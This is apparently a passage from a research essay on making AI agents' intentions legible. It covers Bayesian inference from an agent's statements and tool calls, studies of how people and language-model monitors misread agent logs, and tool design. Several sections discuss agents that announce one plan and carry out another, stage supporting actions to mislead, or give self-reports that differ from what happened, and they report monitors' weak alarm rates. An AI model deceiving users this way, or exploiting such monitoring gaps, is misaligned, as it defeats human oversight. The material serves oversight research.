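In 2020, Sreedharan and colleagues proposed a way to handle the incomplete list of goals. They add an "unknown" model, which makes every possible behaviour equally likely, as though the agent were acting at random. The observer initially considers this model improbable, but she considers it more likely when the agent does something that none of her other models predict. She can then conclude that she doesn't understand the agent.

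Write *M*<sub>0</sub> for the unknown model, τ for the behaviour so far and θ\* for the agent's true goal. The definitions of explicability and legibility are then

$$\mathcal{E}(\tau)\propto\sum_{M\ne M_0}P(M\mid\tau),\qquad
\mathcal{L}(\tau)\propto\sum_{M\ne M_0,\ \theta(M)=\theta^*}P(M\mid\tau)$$

Legibility counts only those models in explicability that have the right goal, so it can't be high when explicability is low. The older legibility formula is the special case in which the observer assigns zero probability to the unknown model, which is why absurd detours scored so highly under it.

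Suppose the tidying agent's user thinks archiving is nine times as likely as deleting, and gives the unknown model a 1% chance. She sorts commands into five kinds (listing, moving, copying, deleting and sending), each with a probability of 0.2 under the unknown model. The agent then sends the reports to an outside address, which she would expect only one time in a thousand under either goal. If she considered only those two goals, she would remain 90% sure that the agent was archiving, because the command is equally unlikely under both. With the unknown model included, her confidence in archiving drops to 30%, and the probability that she doesn't understand the agent rises from 1% to 67%.

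The five kinds of command are invented for this example, but commands have to be grouped somehow. The robot in one of Sreedharan and colleagues' calculations had about 23 possible routes, so each could have a probability of about 0.04 under the unknown model. The number of possible shell commands is practically unlimited, so if all were equally likely, each would have a probability close to zero. The choice of categories therefore partly determines how soon the observer admits that she is confused.

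Sreedharan and colleagues tested three predictions by showing people maps of an office robot's route. The numbers below exclude people who failed a check question.

| Prediction | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A route is more surprising if the robot passed up more good alternatives | 22, who rated both maps | Surprise of 8.2 against 7.6 out of 10 (p = 0.04) |
| A route that fits two goals is about as surprising as one that fits a single goal | 32 and 31 | Surprise of 2.2 against 1.9 out of 7 (p = 0.4) |
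| An inexplicable route does not reveal the goal | 30 and 31 | On the strange route, 27 of 30 said the goal was neither coffee nor mail; on the ordinary route, 28 of 31 correctly chose coffee |

The third result is the most useful. The strange route ruled out the mail, as in the office example above, but hardly anyone took it as evidence for coffee. The researchers had told people that the robot might have other tasks, and had added a plant and a bin to the map. Some of the 27 may therefore have decided that the robot was going to empty the bin, which is a specific guess rather than an admission of confusion. The second result is weak support, since a study of 63 people could easily miss a small difference.

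Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, treat the unknown model as an opening for new hypotheses. The observer can learn from it that her list of hypotheses is wrong, but not what to add. It also does not protect her from an agent that hides what it is doing by behaving as she expects, because such behaviour fits a model she already holds.

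Their observer also doesn't expect the agent to be thinking about her. This simplification is reasonable for a robot fetching coffee, but it fails once the agent makes announcements, because the agent writes them for someone to read.

### Combining a statement with an action

Testimony can enter the calculation as another piece of evidence. If *s* is the agent's statement and *a* its action, the odds of archiving over deleting are

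$$\frac{P(\text{archive}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{delete}\mid s,a)}=\frac{P(\text{archive})}{P(\text{delete})}\times\frac{P(s\mid\text{archive})}{P(s\mid\text{delete})}\times\frac{P(a\mid\text{archive})}{P(a\mid\text{delete})}$$

The user multiplies her prior odds of archiving by how much more likely archiving makes the statement, and then by how much more likely it makes the action.

*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2023) compared a model of this form with human judgement. A person and a robot were fetching one of four gems from a maze, and the person might say, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" In one maze, the person could reach the green gem without help, and the red gem was nearer a different door. The request therefore pointed to the yellow or blue gem, and the pair's movements showed which. The model computed what each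 goal would require and used GPT-3 to estimate how likely the person was to phrase the request that way.

The model's answers correlated closely with those of human observers (0.965). At the start, people who saw the instruction gave the true goal a probability of 0.51, compared with 0.23 for those who didn't, which is about what guessing among four gems would give. By the end, the two groups had reached 0.94 and 0.92. The instruction therefore helped mainly early on, which matters to a user whose agent might do something irreversible halfway through.

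A later system does better with both kinds of evidence than with either alone. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant that infers what a person wants before helping. The average probability it gave to the true goal was as follows:

| Evidence used | Gem mazes | Household tasks |
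|---|---|---|
| Words and actions | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

If the person asks for a red key when there are three, the assistant can use her movements to work out which one she means.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also describe a mistake that observers can make when they take part in the task. An assistant that has been standing still might treat its own inactivity as evidence that the person's goal requires no help. They avoid this by not letting the assistant count its own actions as evidence. Users need similar caution. If a user tells her agent to create an archive folder, the new folder shows that the agent follows instructions, but not what it would have done without them.

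Both systems choose from a fixed list of goals. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) instead has a language model write the list and revise it as a simulated cook works. Combining the cook's stated preferences with its actions cut the robot's mistaken steps to 4.9 per meal, from over 11 for methods that used only one of them. But the robot's best guess at the dish was right only 57.5% of the time, close to the 56.7% for a method that relied on dialogue. Letting the robot ask roughly two questions per meal raised this to between 75% and 79%. A user can also ask her agent questions, such as "Will you delete anything?", though she would have to weigh the answer as she would its other statements.

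These experiments support combining words and actions when the speaker is sincere. The speakers were people or simulated people who wanted help, and the observer was usually a program. None of the speakers was a software agent that might say one thing and do another.

### When the agent may not mean what it says

Suppose the user's prior odds are 9 to 1 that the agent will archive the reports rather than delete them. The agent writes, "I will archive," which it would do with probability 0.95 if it meant to archive them. It then runs a delete command, which has a probability of 0.6 if it means to delete the reports and 0.02 if it means to archive them, since an archiving agent occasionally removes a duplicate. The user's conclusion should depend on how often she thinks an agent that meant to delete the reports would write the same sentence.

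| | Trusting reader | Wary reader |
|---|---|---|
| A deleting agent would say "I will archive" | 10% of the time | 90% of the time |
| Odds of archiving after the statement | 9 × 0.95/0.10 = 85.5 | 9 × 0.95/0.90 = 9.5 |
| Odds after the delete command | 85.5 × 0.02/0.6 = 2.85 | 9.5 × 0.02/0.6 ≈ 0.32 |
| Probability of archiving | 74% | 24% |

Both readers saw the same statement and the same command. The trusting reader still thinks the agent is archiving, because her trust in its statement outweighs the command's evidence of deletion. The wary reader gives archiving almost the same probability as she would if the agent had said nothing (23%). A reader who thinks a deleting agent would say "I will archive" about 28% of the time would find the two goals equally likely.

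The multiplication is ordinary probability theory, but the figures are invented. If deleting agents say this only 10% of the time, the trusting reader reasons correctly when she looks for an innocent explanation. Even then, she has a one-in-four chance of being wrong, and an agent with good intentions can still delete the wrong files. She would do better to check what the command removes. If it names the folder that holds all the reports, the probability of that command under archiving might be 0.001 instead of 0.02, and her confidence that the agent is archiving would fall to 12%.

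Choosing between 10% and 90% is the hard part. *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports on a game resembling the prisoner's dilemma, in which 42 people could talk with a GPT-4o agent before each choice. People cooperated in 64.5% of rounds, and in about 72% of those where they had just said they would. The statement therefore raised the odds of cooperation only from about 1.8 to 2.6. It was weak evidence because people had also said they would cooperate before nearly half of their defections.

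Zhang and colleagues then had eight open-weight language models predict the choices from people's earlier decisions and from what they said. The models gave far too much weight to what people said. Seeing the conversation raised their accuracy from 76% to 95% when people kept their word, but cut it from 65% to 17% when they broke it. When people announced a choice they hadn't yet made in that game, the models put the chance of follow-through at 69%, but the true rate was 40%. Adding the conversation to earlier decisions didn't help separate cooperation from defection. These rates are for people and may be very different for agents, but the result suggests basing trust in an agent on how often its past announcements matched its logs.

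Some formal models allow for false statements. The listener in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) assumes that anything it hears is true with a fixed probability, 1 − ε. A fixed probability is simple, but an agent may have more reason to mislead the user when it is about to do something she would object to. *AutoToM* (2025) instead makes the truth of a statement depend on the speaker's aim. A speaker is likely to say what it believes if it wants to help, but not if it wants to hinder.

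That helps only if the reader can tell which kind of speaker she is dealing with. In one example from *MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2024), Jessica sends Kevin to look for a magazine in a cabinet that doesn't contain one. She may want to mislead him, or she may be mistaken about where it is. The benchmark removes this ambiguity by stating in the question that she knows what is in the cabinet. The tidying agent's user isn't told what the agent believes. If it says "I will archive" and then issues a delete command, it could be deceiving the user, or it could wrongly believe the folder is a spare copy.

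### When words and actions share a cause

The odds formula assumes that the statement and the action are independent once the goal is known. But the same model writes the agent's messages and its tool calls, so one misunderstanding can affect both. In one of the games run by Ufeoshi and colleagues, Claude described both players choosing Option A as cooperation, although Option A was defection. An agent with that misunderstanding could promise to cooperate and then choose Option A, mistaking it for cooperation.

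To allow for this, the last ratio in the formula should use *P(a | G, s)*, the probability of the action given both the goal *G* and what the agent has already said. This can make a large difference even when words and actions agree. Suppose the wary reader, at 9.5 to 1 after the announcement, sees the agent create an archive folder. Archiving agents do this half the time and deleting agents only 5% of the time, so the independent formula multiplies her odds by ten, to 95 to 1. But suppose that deleting agents that have said "I will archive" are trying to mislead her, and also create the folder half the time to support their story. The folder is then no evidence either way, and her odds should stay at 9.5 to 1. With the independent formula, she would have put the risk of deletion at about 1% when it was about 10%.

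Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested a similar independence assumption for beliefs. They gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, playing the hidden-role game Werewolf and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked for 16 outputs, including probabilities, decisions and bets. In their statistical model, a single hidden degree of belief influences all 16 outputs, which are otherwise unrelated.

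For the most capable models, a belief inferred from a model's stated probabilities predicted its decisions, and one inferred from its decisions predicted its stated probabilities. These predictions ranked cases correctly roughly 80% to 95% of the time. Adding a second hidden quantity brought no detectable improvement, which suggests that the outputs had little else in common. Weaker models were much less predictable.

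This is encouraging for a reader who wants to treat an agent's words and actions as two readings of the same underlying state. However, the hidden state was a belief about the world, not a goal, and the models had no evident reason to mislead anyone. Smolin and Wilder also compared answers to different instructions about the same case, whereas an agent that has announced a plan chooses its next tool call with that announcement in its prompt, so the announcement can influence the action directly. An agent that wrote "I will archive" out of habit, before it had settled on anything, might archive the reports because it had said it would.

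## How people and models read agent logs

People who supervise agents at work rarely have time to read a log as a Bayesian observer would, considering how likely each line is under every goal she has in mind. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers and found that they aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. The developers had trouble reviewing code that agents had written, so some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. They were heavy users of agents, and most had years of programming experience, so other people probably find the work even harder.

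A good shortcut could lead to nearly the same conclusions as the full calculation. It works if the reader looks for evidence that distinguishes between the possibilities and becomes more confident only when she finds some.

### Small errors in long traces

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people check Magentic-UI's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants ran several jobs at once and could read the agent's trace as it worked. They found the trace long and repetitive, and missed small errors that changed the result.

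One participant asked the agent to add a pizza, garlic puffs and fries to an online shopping cart. According to the log, the agent had added three items. The participant believed this, but the browser showed only two. Much of the text in Magentic-UI's trace is the agent's description of its own actions, so this line was probably closer to a self-report than to a record of what happened on the shop's website.

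Another task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said this defeated the purpose, but trusted it anyway.

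In the second study, the researchers replaced the long trace with three kinds of summary and asked participants whether the agent's finished answer was correct. The Flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order. The Citation design was a short written justification with links to screenshots. The Specification listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed.

| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers recognised | Average time |
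|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each design came with different questions, which may account for some of these differences. The participants' explanations are more revealing. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process was reasonable or logical, or that they would have done the same.

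A reasonable process is weak evidence that an agent's answer is right, because the agent can follow one and still make a mistake at one step. Suppose the process looks reasonable in 95% of runs that end in a right answer and in 80% of runs that end in a wrong one. Seeing a reasonable process should then raise a reader's confidence in the answer from 50% to only 54%. The Flowchart showed participants the part of the agent's work least likely to reveal a mistake.

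The third study compared the ordinary trace with a new display that linked a list of requirements and assumptions to the relevant lines and screenshots.

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they accepted a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

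People caught errors faster with the new display but judged hardly more answers correctly. The confidence ratings are more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less confident than people who accepted a right one, so low confidence was a useful sign of error. With the new display, that difference disappeared. The study was small and the margins of error are wide, but a plausible cause is that the display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent reported meeting in its trace, even when the trace was wrong. Participants may have mistaken these self-reports for independent checks.

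### Reconstructing a process from text

Readers who judge an agent by its process must also work out what that process was. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which parts of a model's reasoning text influenced what came next. They took two models' reasoning about simple arithmetic problems, deleted one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it.

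Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions, each time choosing the influential sentence from four. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where at least half of them chose the same sentence, that choice was right only 42% of the time.

In one example, a man runs sprints of 60 metres, and the model writes, "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that influenced this was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model went on to something else. A reader would naturally point to a different sentence, one that restates the problem, including the distance, but deleting that sentence made no difference, presumably because the distance was still in the question.

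The test concerns only the wording of single sentences, and someone could fail it and still understand correctly that the model was multiplying distances. Still, it suggests caution about explanations such as "the agent deleted the folder because it had noticed the duplicates", even when the remark about duplicates comes just before the deletion.

### Checks that could not have found the fault

A user who distrusts the text can test the result herself. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how well people choose such tests. They had 36 participants use a coding agent to write short Python functions. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke a written requirement but passed the automatic checks that participants had to run. Participants were warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

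The researchers traced how far participants got in 71 of these tasks:

| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the requirements | 40 |
| Obtained a result that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, for a total of 28, or 39%. Nearly everyone checked something, but in 23 tasks they only ran checks such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code.

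In one task, the function had to add up a member's charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The supplied example still gave the right total, and so would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge of 50 and a refund of 50 would have exposed the defect by returning 50 instead of zero. A Bayesian observer would learn nothing about refunds from running the supplied example, even repeatedly, because the result is the same with or without the defect.

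Participants were usually confident even when they missed the defect, rating their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 such tasks where they gave a rating. In the first round, their confidence averaged 4.30 when they fixed the defect and 4.12 when they missed it. After the researchers showed them how their solutions had done, their confidence barely changed, but they fixed 51% of silent defects in the second round, up from 28%. They improved mostly because they chose better checks and interpreted them better.

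Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they caught a defect and 3.49 when they missed one. They spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they caught the defect. These results suggest that people know roughly how hard they looked but not whether they looked in the right place.

A visible failure made people more careful, but a single success afterwards may have been enough to undo what they had learned. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

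The tidying agent's user could make the same kind of mistake. She might open the archive, count 38 reports and conclude that the agent had done as it said. But she would count 38 whether or not it had also deleted some drafts, so she would need to look for the drafts.

### Judging promises

A user reading an agent's announcement has to recognise that it is a commitment and then estimate how likely the agent is to keep it. In an experiment with human promises, Chen and Houser (2016, *Promises and lies*) found that people were much better at recognising a promise than at judging how likely it was to be kept.

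The messages came from a three-player game in which one player could write a note urging another to trust them. If the other player trusted the writer, the writer could either share the gains or take everything. Chen and Houser showed 80 of these handwritten notes to 93 students, who classified each as a promise or empty talk and guessed what its writer had done. The students earned money for correct guesses.

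| | Promises (62) | Empty talk (18) |
|---|---|---|
| Students who expected the writer to cooperate | 71% | 28% |
| Writers who cooperated | 58% | 33% |
| Correct guesses | 53% | 62% |

The students were right to trust promises more than empty talk, but they trusted promises too much. They also predicted which promises the writers would keep no better than random guessing, which would have been right about 51% of the time.

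Writers kept only 32% of the promises that mentioned money, but the students trusted these as much as any others. The published figures imply that writers kept about 72% of the remaining promises, so the students' 71% would have been almost exactly right for those. The students relied instead on length, which didn't predict whether a writer would cooperate. Ten extra words made them about three percentage points more likely to believe a promise.

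Chen and Houser found the clue about money in the same notes they used to measure it, and it may apply only to games played for money. The preference for long promises is more troubling for agents, because a language model can write three paragraphs of reassurance as easily as one line, whereas a longer note takes a person at least some effort.

Eight language models tested by Zhang and colleagues also gave too much weight to promises when predicting what people would do in a cooperation game. The researchers added the sentence "I will choose to cooperate this round" to conversations in which the player hadn't promised to cooperate. On average, this shifted the models' forecasts 1.34 times as much as reversing the player's previous decision did. In the players' actual behaviour, a promise to cooperate had only about a third (0.35) of the weight of the previous decision. The comparison is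 rough because the first number measures the effect of an edit and the second a correlation.

The models also learned too little from broken promises. When a player had already broken one, reading the earlier conversation lowered the predicted chance of cooperation from 60% to 49%, but these players actually cooperated only 29% of the time. Zhang and colleagues then gave the models a record that paired each earlier statement with what the player went on to do, and the prediction fell to 40%. For promises that went against a player's earlier choices, the record lowered the predicted rate of follow-through to the true rate.

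The models could have inferred most of this from the conversations and decisions they already had, but they did much better when someone had matched each conversation to its decision. A user reading an agent's messages and log is in a similar position, and a list of the agent's past announcements, each beside its outcome, would probably help her more than a longer log.

### Models as goal recognisers

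If people don't have time to infer an agent's goal from its actions, a language model might do it for them. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues tested this in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), using four standard planning domains, including stacking blocks and delivering packages. They gave each model the rules, the starting situation, a list of possible goals and some of the actions from a plan. They asked it to assign a probability to every goal and name the most likely one, or several if they tied. They counted an answer as correct if it included the true goal.

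For comparison, they used a program that counts how many of each goal's landmarks, or unavoidable steps, appear among the actions.

| Share of actions shown | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5 9B | Landmark program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 47% | 44% | 3% | 45% |
| 30% | 69% | 37% | 32% | 7% | 59% |
| 50% | 77% | 45% | 36% | 7% | 69% |
| 70% | 86% | 55% | 38% | 21% | 87% |
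| 100% | 97% | 79% | 45% | 25% | 99% |

GPT-OSS's early lead over the landmark program is partly an effect of the scoring. After seeing 10% of the actions, GPT-OSS named almost five goals on average, while the program named 1.3. Naming several goals is sensible when there is little evidence, and GPT-OSS narrowed its answers to 1.3 goals once it had seen all the actions. GPT-4o also named fewer goals as it saw more actions, but it was no more likely to include the right one.

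The models' explanations contained several kinds of error. GPT-4o often gave reasons that contradicted its own probabilities. In one case it wrote that no goal on the list mentioned a certain block, when several did. It tended to favour the first goal listed. GPT-5.4 reasoned more carefully about missing steps but settled on an answer too early, and once worked out the wrong final stack of blocks even though it had seen every move. GPT-OSS sometimes mistook a half-finished arrangement for the goal. Qwen often returned no answer.

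The prompt may have made the task harder than necessary, because the models had to give probabilities before their explanation and weren't told that some actions might be missing. OpenAI has also released stronger models since. But the models had advantages that a reader of a real agent's log lacks. They had a complete list of goals and exact rules, and none of the plans was meant to mislead them.

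### Models as log monitors

A busy user may only want to know whether the agent made a choice that she would have wanted to make herself, rather than read a full account of its goals. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark that tests whether models can find such choices. Its most realistic part uses 100 sessions from SWE-chat, the collection of real coding sessions used in the studies of agents' reports. The researchers cut each session off just before the user objected to something, and the model had to identify the decision that needed the user's attention. In one example, the agent's clean-up step risked deleting saved data that the user had wanted to keep.

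Eight models read the original logs, and two other models judged how closely the answers matched the decision in question. The eight models scored between 0.26 and 0.51 out of 1. Sun and colleagues also tried first reorganising each log with a simple program that grouped each request with the actions and responses that followed it, and separated the current task from earlier ones. This raised the average score from 0.42 to 0.47.

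These scores may understate what the monitors can do, because each session had only one accepted answer. A monitor that pointed out some other questionable decision would get little credit, even if the user would have wanted to know about it.

A monitor that raises the alarm constantly would also catch most of these decisions, so Sun and colleagues tested three of the models on 50 sessions that warranted an alarm and 50 that didn't. Dividing the first alarm rate by the second shows how much an alarm should change a user's mind:

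| Monitor | Alarms when warranted | Alarms when not warranted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, original log | 90% | 88% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, reorganised log | 94% | 84% | 1.1 |
| Kimi K3, original log | 50% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Kimi K3, reorganised log | 58% | 30% | 1.9 |
| GLM-5.3, original log | 46% | 36% | 1.3 |
| GLM-5.3, reorganised log | 54% | 16% | 3.4 |

Suppose one session in ten contains a decision the user should know about. If GPT-5.6 Luna raised an alarm after reading the original log, the probability that the session contained such a decision would still be about 10%, so the user could ignore the alarm. An alarm from GLM-5.3 reading the reorganised log would raise the probability to 27%, which is high enough to justify checking the session. If GLM-5.3 raised no alarm, the probability would still be about 6%.

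Sun and colleagues reviewed the cases that the same three models got wrong using reorganised logs. In every case, the model had been given all the events that mattered but didn't identify them as relevant, so missing evidence doesn't explain the monitors' failures in these sessions. Longer sessions made the problem worse. With the original logs, the models cited at least one relevant piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions but only 42% of the longest third.

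Models seem to do better when they have a specific claim to check. FaithDetector, which compares each claim in an agent's report with the log, caught 87% of unfaithful claims, although it used a newer model and the two tests aren't directly comparable. A claim that all tests passed gives the checker something specific to look for, which it lacks when it has only the log or a report that leaves out most of what the agent did.

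### What this means for the reading premise

None of these readers behaved quite like the Bayesian observer. GPT-OSS came closest, considering several possible goals at first and settling on one as evidence came in, but only in small worlds with known rules. People often took a reasonable process, a long promise or a passing example as good evidence, even though each was nearly as likely to appear if something had gone wrong.

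The redundancy argument's reading premise requires only that the user understand the agent's statement in enough detail and in time to object. That still looks realistic for a short, specific announcement. Chen and Houser's students could tell a promise from empty talk, and most people who saw a robot display "TURNING LEFT" knew what it would do next. The premise is much weaker when the statement is one line in a long trace, or when the user has to notice what it leaves out. It also doesn't cover how far to trust a statement she has understood, which both the students and the models misjudged.

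Poor reading is at least as serious a problem for anyone who wants agents to act legibly. The calculations that make an early archive folder good evidence assume that the observer notices the command and considers what else could explain it. Someone who overlooks a missing item in a shopping cart may well overlook `mkdir` too. An action that would inform an ideal observer may not inform the user, so an agent designer would have to test it on the people or models who will read the log.

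## What makes a tool call reveal its purpose

A reader can learn an agent's aim from a tool call only if an agent with a different aim would have been less likely to make it. Roboticists can score a single action by this standard, and their method carries over to software fairly easily.

### Scoring one action

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, studied robot arms that help people with motor impairments. The person steers with a joystick while the robot guesses which object they want and helps them towards it. If a tissue and a cup lie in nearly the same direction, the person can't tell which one the robot has chosen, so they keep steering in case the robot is wrong. The robot needs to show its guess about the person's goal, just as the tidying agent needs to show how it has interpreted the user's request.

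The older legibility formula scores a whole path, which is no use to a robot whose user may push the joystick at any moment. Liu and colleagues instead score each action *a* in the current situation *s*:

$$\mathcal{L}(a\mid s,\theta^*)=\log \pi(a\mid s,\theta^*)-\log\max_{\theta\neq\theta^*}\pi(a\mid s,\theta)$$

Here θ\* is the goal the robot has inferred, and π(*a* | *s*, θ) is how likely someone pursuing goal θ is to take that action. The last term uses only the alternative goal most easily confused with θ\*. A positive score means the action fits the inferred goal best, a score near zero means it fits another goal about equally well, and a negative score means it fits another goal better.

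For a tidying agent that intends to archive the reports, the scores might be as follows. The probabilities are illustrative, and the columns don't add up to one because each row describes a different point in the job.

| Next action | Probability if archiving | Probability if deleting | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the files | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Create an archive folder and move the reports into it | 0.6 | 0.05 | log 12 ≈ 2.5 |
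| Run a script without explaining it | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

A score of 2.5 multiplies the odds on archiving by 12, which would take an undecided user from 50% to 92%. The script doesn't change her confidence, whatever the agent announced. If an announcement had made her 90% confident, she would still be 90% confident after the script started, based entirely on the announcement.

In *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024) found that people watching a puzzle game relied mostly on the player's moves, but also used timing and whether a goal was solvable, especially when the moves were uninformative. A user might similarly treat a long pause before a script runs as a clue to the agent's goal, though a slow server would cause the same pause.

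The score depends heavily on which alternatives the designer considers. If the agent might also be planning to compress the reports, and would then create the same folder and make the same move with probability 0.4, the score for archiving drops from 2.5 to about 0.4. The score also depends on the folder's name. An agent that meant to delete the reports might well gather them in a folder called `temp` first, so part of the evidence in "create an archive folder" comes from a name the agent chose.

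A high score is useful only on an early step that the user can undo, because `rm` also scores highly when an agent means to delete the reports, but running it deletes them.

The robot chooses the action with the highest value of λ𝓛 + *Q*, where *Q* measures progress towards the inferred goal and λ sets the weight given to legibility, 𝓛. In a simulation, 20 people steered a dot towards one of two neighbouring objects. The researchers paused the dot halfway and asked which object the system thought they wanted. With λ at 0, people were right 54% of the time, about the same as guessing. They were right 96% of the time with λ at 5 and 99% with λ at 10, though some found the strongest setting too assertive. With a real arm and 15 people, legible help cut steering effort by 27% but made each reach 12% longer, at 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9.

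Liu and colleagues didn't test a robot that is confident and wrong, but they warn that legible help could make its mistaken belief more prominent and harder to ignore. That would be an advantage for the tidying agent's user, as long as the agent stopped when she objected.

No published study appears to have optimised a language-model agent's tool calls for legibility to people. Recent work on legible behaviour, including Persiani and Hellström's mirror agent, still uses grid worlds. The formula suggests some design choices for software, but most of the evidence for them comes from elsewhere.

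### Choosing the tools and the order of steps

If an agent does everything through a tool that runs arbitrary scripts, archiving and deleting can look the same in its log. A developer can instead give it separate tools called `archive_files` and `delete_files`. An agent that means to archive files has little reason to call `delete_files`, so a call to either tool should clearly indicate the agent's purpose. If each tool does what its name suggests, that name is also better evidence than one the agent gives its own script, because the developer chose it.

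Planning researchers call this *goal recognition design*, which means changing an environment so that agents reveal their goals sooner. Their measure is worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps an agent can take before its goal becomes clear. If the tidying agent always lists the files first and then uses a tool named for its purpose, the worst-case distinctiveness is one. If it lists the files and then runs `tidy.py` whatever its goal, the calls never distinguish the two goals.

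To test the idea with people as the agents, Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, had 200 people move through small grid mazes to an assigned goal. Some used the original mazes, and others used versions in which software had changed up to 20 cells. A standard inference program identified people's goals from part of their route more accurately in the redesigned mazes.

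The best designs came from a model trained on how people had moved in earlier mazes. It predicted 84% of moves in new data, compared with 71% for the assumption that people take the shortest route. A tool designer should likewise look at how agents use a set of tools before assuming they will use it efficiently. But a program did the inferring, so the experiment doesn't show that people would find the redesigned mazes easier to read.

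A developer has to improve an agent's tools only once, whereas an agent that takes a less efficient route to make its purpose clear does extra work on every job. *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) weighs this trade-off for a robot waiter that can't pass between two tables, although customers expect it to. The restaurant can put up barriers so that customers expect the route the robot has to take. The paper also points out that this approach has a limit, since a robot in a cage behaves exactly as expected but gets nothing done. Similarly, an agent whose only tool was `archive_files` would be easy to understand, but it couldn't sort drafts from final versions. A sensible compromise might be to keep a tool that runs scripts but give it no permission to delete anything. The study didn't involve software tools, so this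 is an argument by analogy.

The order of steps can also make an agent's aim clearer without adding any work. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, give the example of two people assembling a cabinet. If one of them collects all the frame pieces before building anything, the other can see that the drawers are left to her. The paper's simulations paired a leader who knew which item to collect next with a follower who had to work it out. When the leader acted legibly, the pair finished in significantly fewer steps on five of seven grid sizes. On the three largest grids, the follower identified each item roughly 8 to 17 steps sooner.

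When the observer uses what she learns, legible action can make up for the extra effort it takes. It did so less reliably when a leader and follower chased prey that ran away. The legible leader saved about 23 of 113 steps on the smallest grid but none on the two larger ones, possibly because signalling gave the prey time to cluster. All the followers were programs that watched constantly, which a user with other work to do won't do.

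The tidying agent would do well to archive the signed reports before touching the drafts. Better still, it could first copy everything to storage where it has no permission to delete. The copy is weak evidence of the agent's aim, since a careful agent that meant to delete the reports might make one too, but the user could recover her reports either way.

### Splitting work into changes a user can check

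*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing legible tool calls with people. It presents PISTA, an agent for Microsoft Excel that stops after each step so that the user can review it. Eight people tried an early version on a warehouse restocking task. This version highlighted every cell that a step had changed, but several participants found this insufficient because it didn't show how the agent had computed the new values. Very small steps interrupted their work, and large ones were hard to check.

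The finished version pauses when it has changed data or a formula, or made a decision that affects later steps. It groups smaller operations. It shows the formula, the cells the formula reads and the cells it fills. If one formula fills 500 cells, the user can check the formula instead of each cell. Likewise, the tidying agent should present moving 38 reports as one change and deleting the drafts left behind as another.

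A PISTA user can also correct a single step. If later steps depend on it, PISTA redoes them on a new branch and keeps the old version for comparison. Participants in the early study were reluctant to edit anything because they couldn't predict what else would change.

Sixteen people then did one financial task with PISTA and another with a plain version of the same agent, which made all its changes and then summarised them.

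| | PISTA | Plain agent |
|---|---|---|
| Subtasks completed | 53% | 50% |
| Issues found per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Relevant points in people's explanations of what the agent did | 4.38 | 2.94 |
| Words per prompt | 12.9 | 27.6 |

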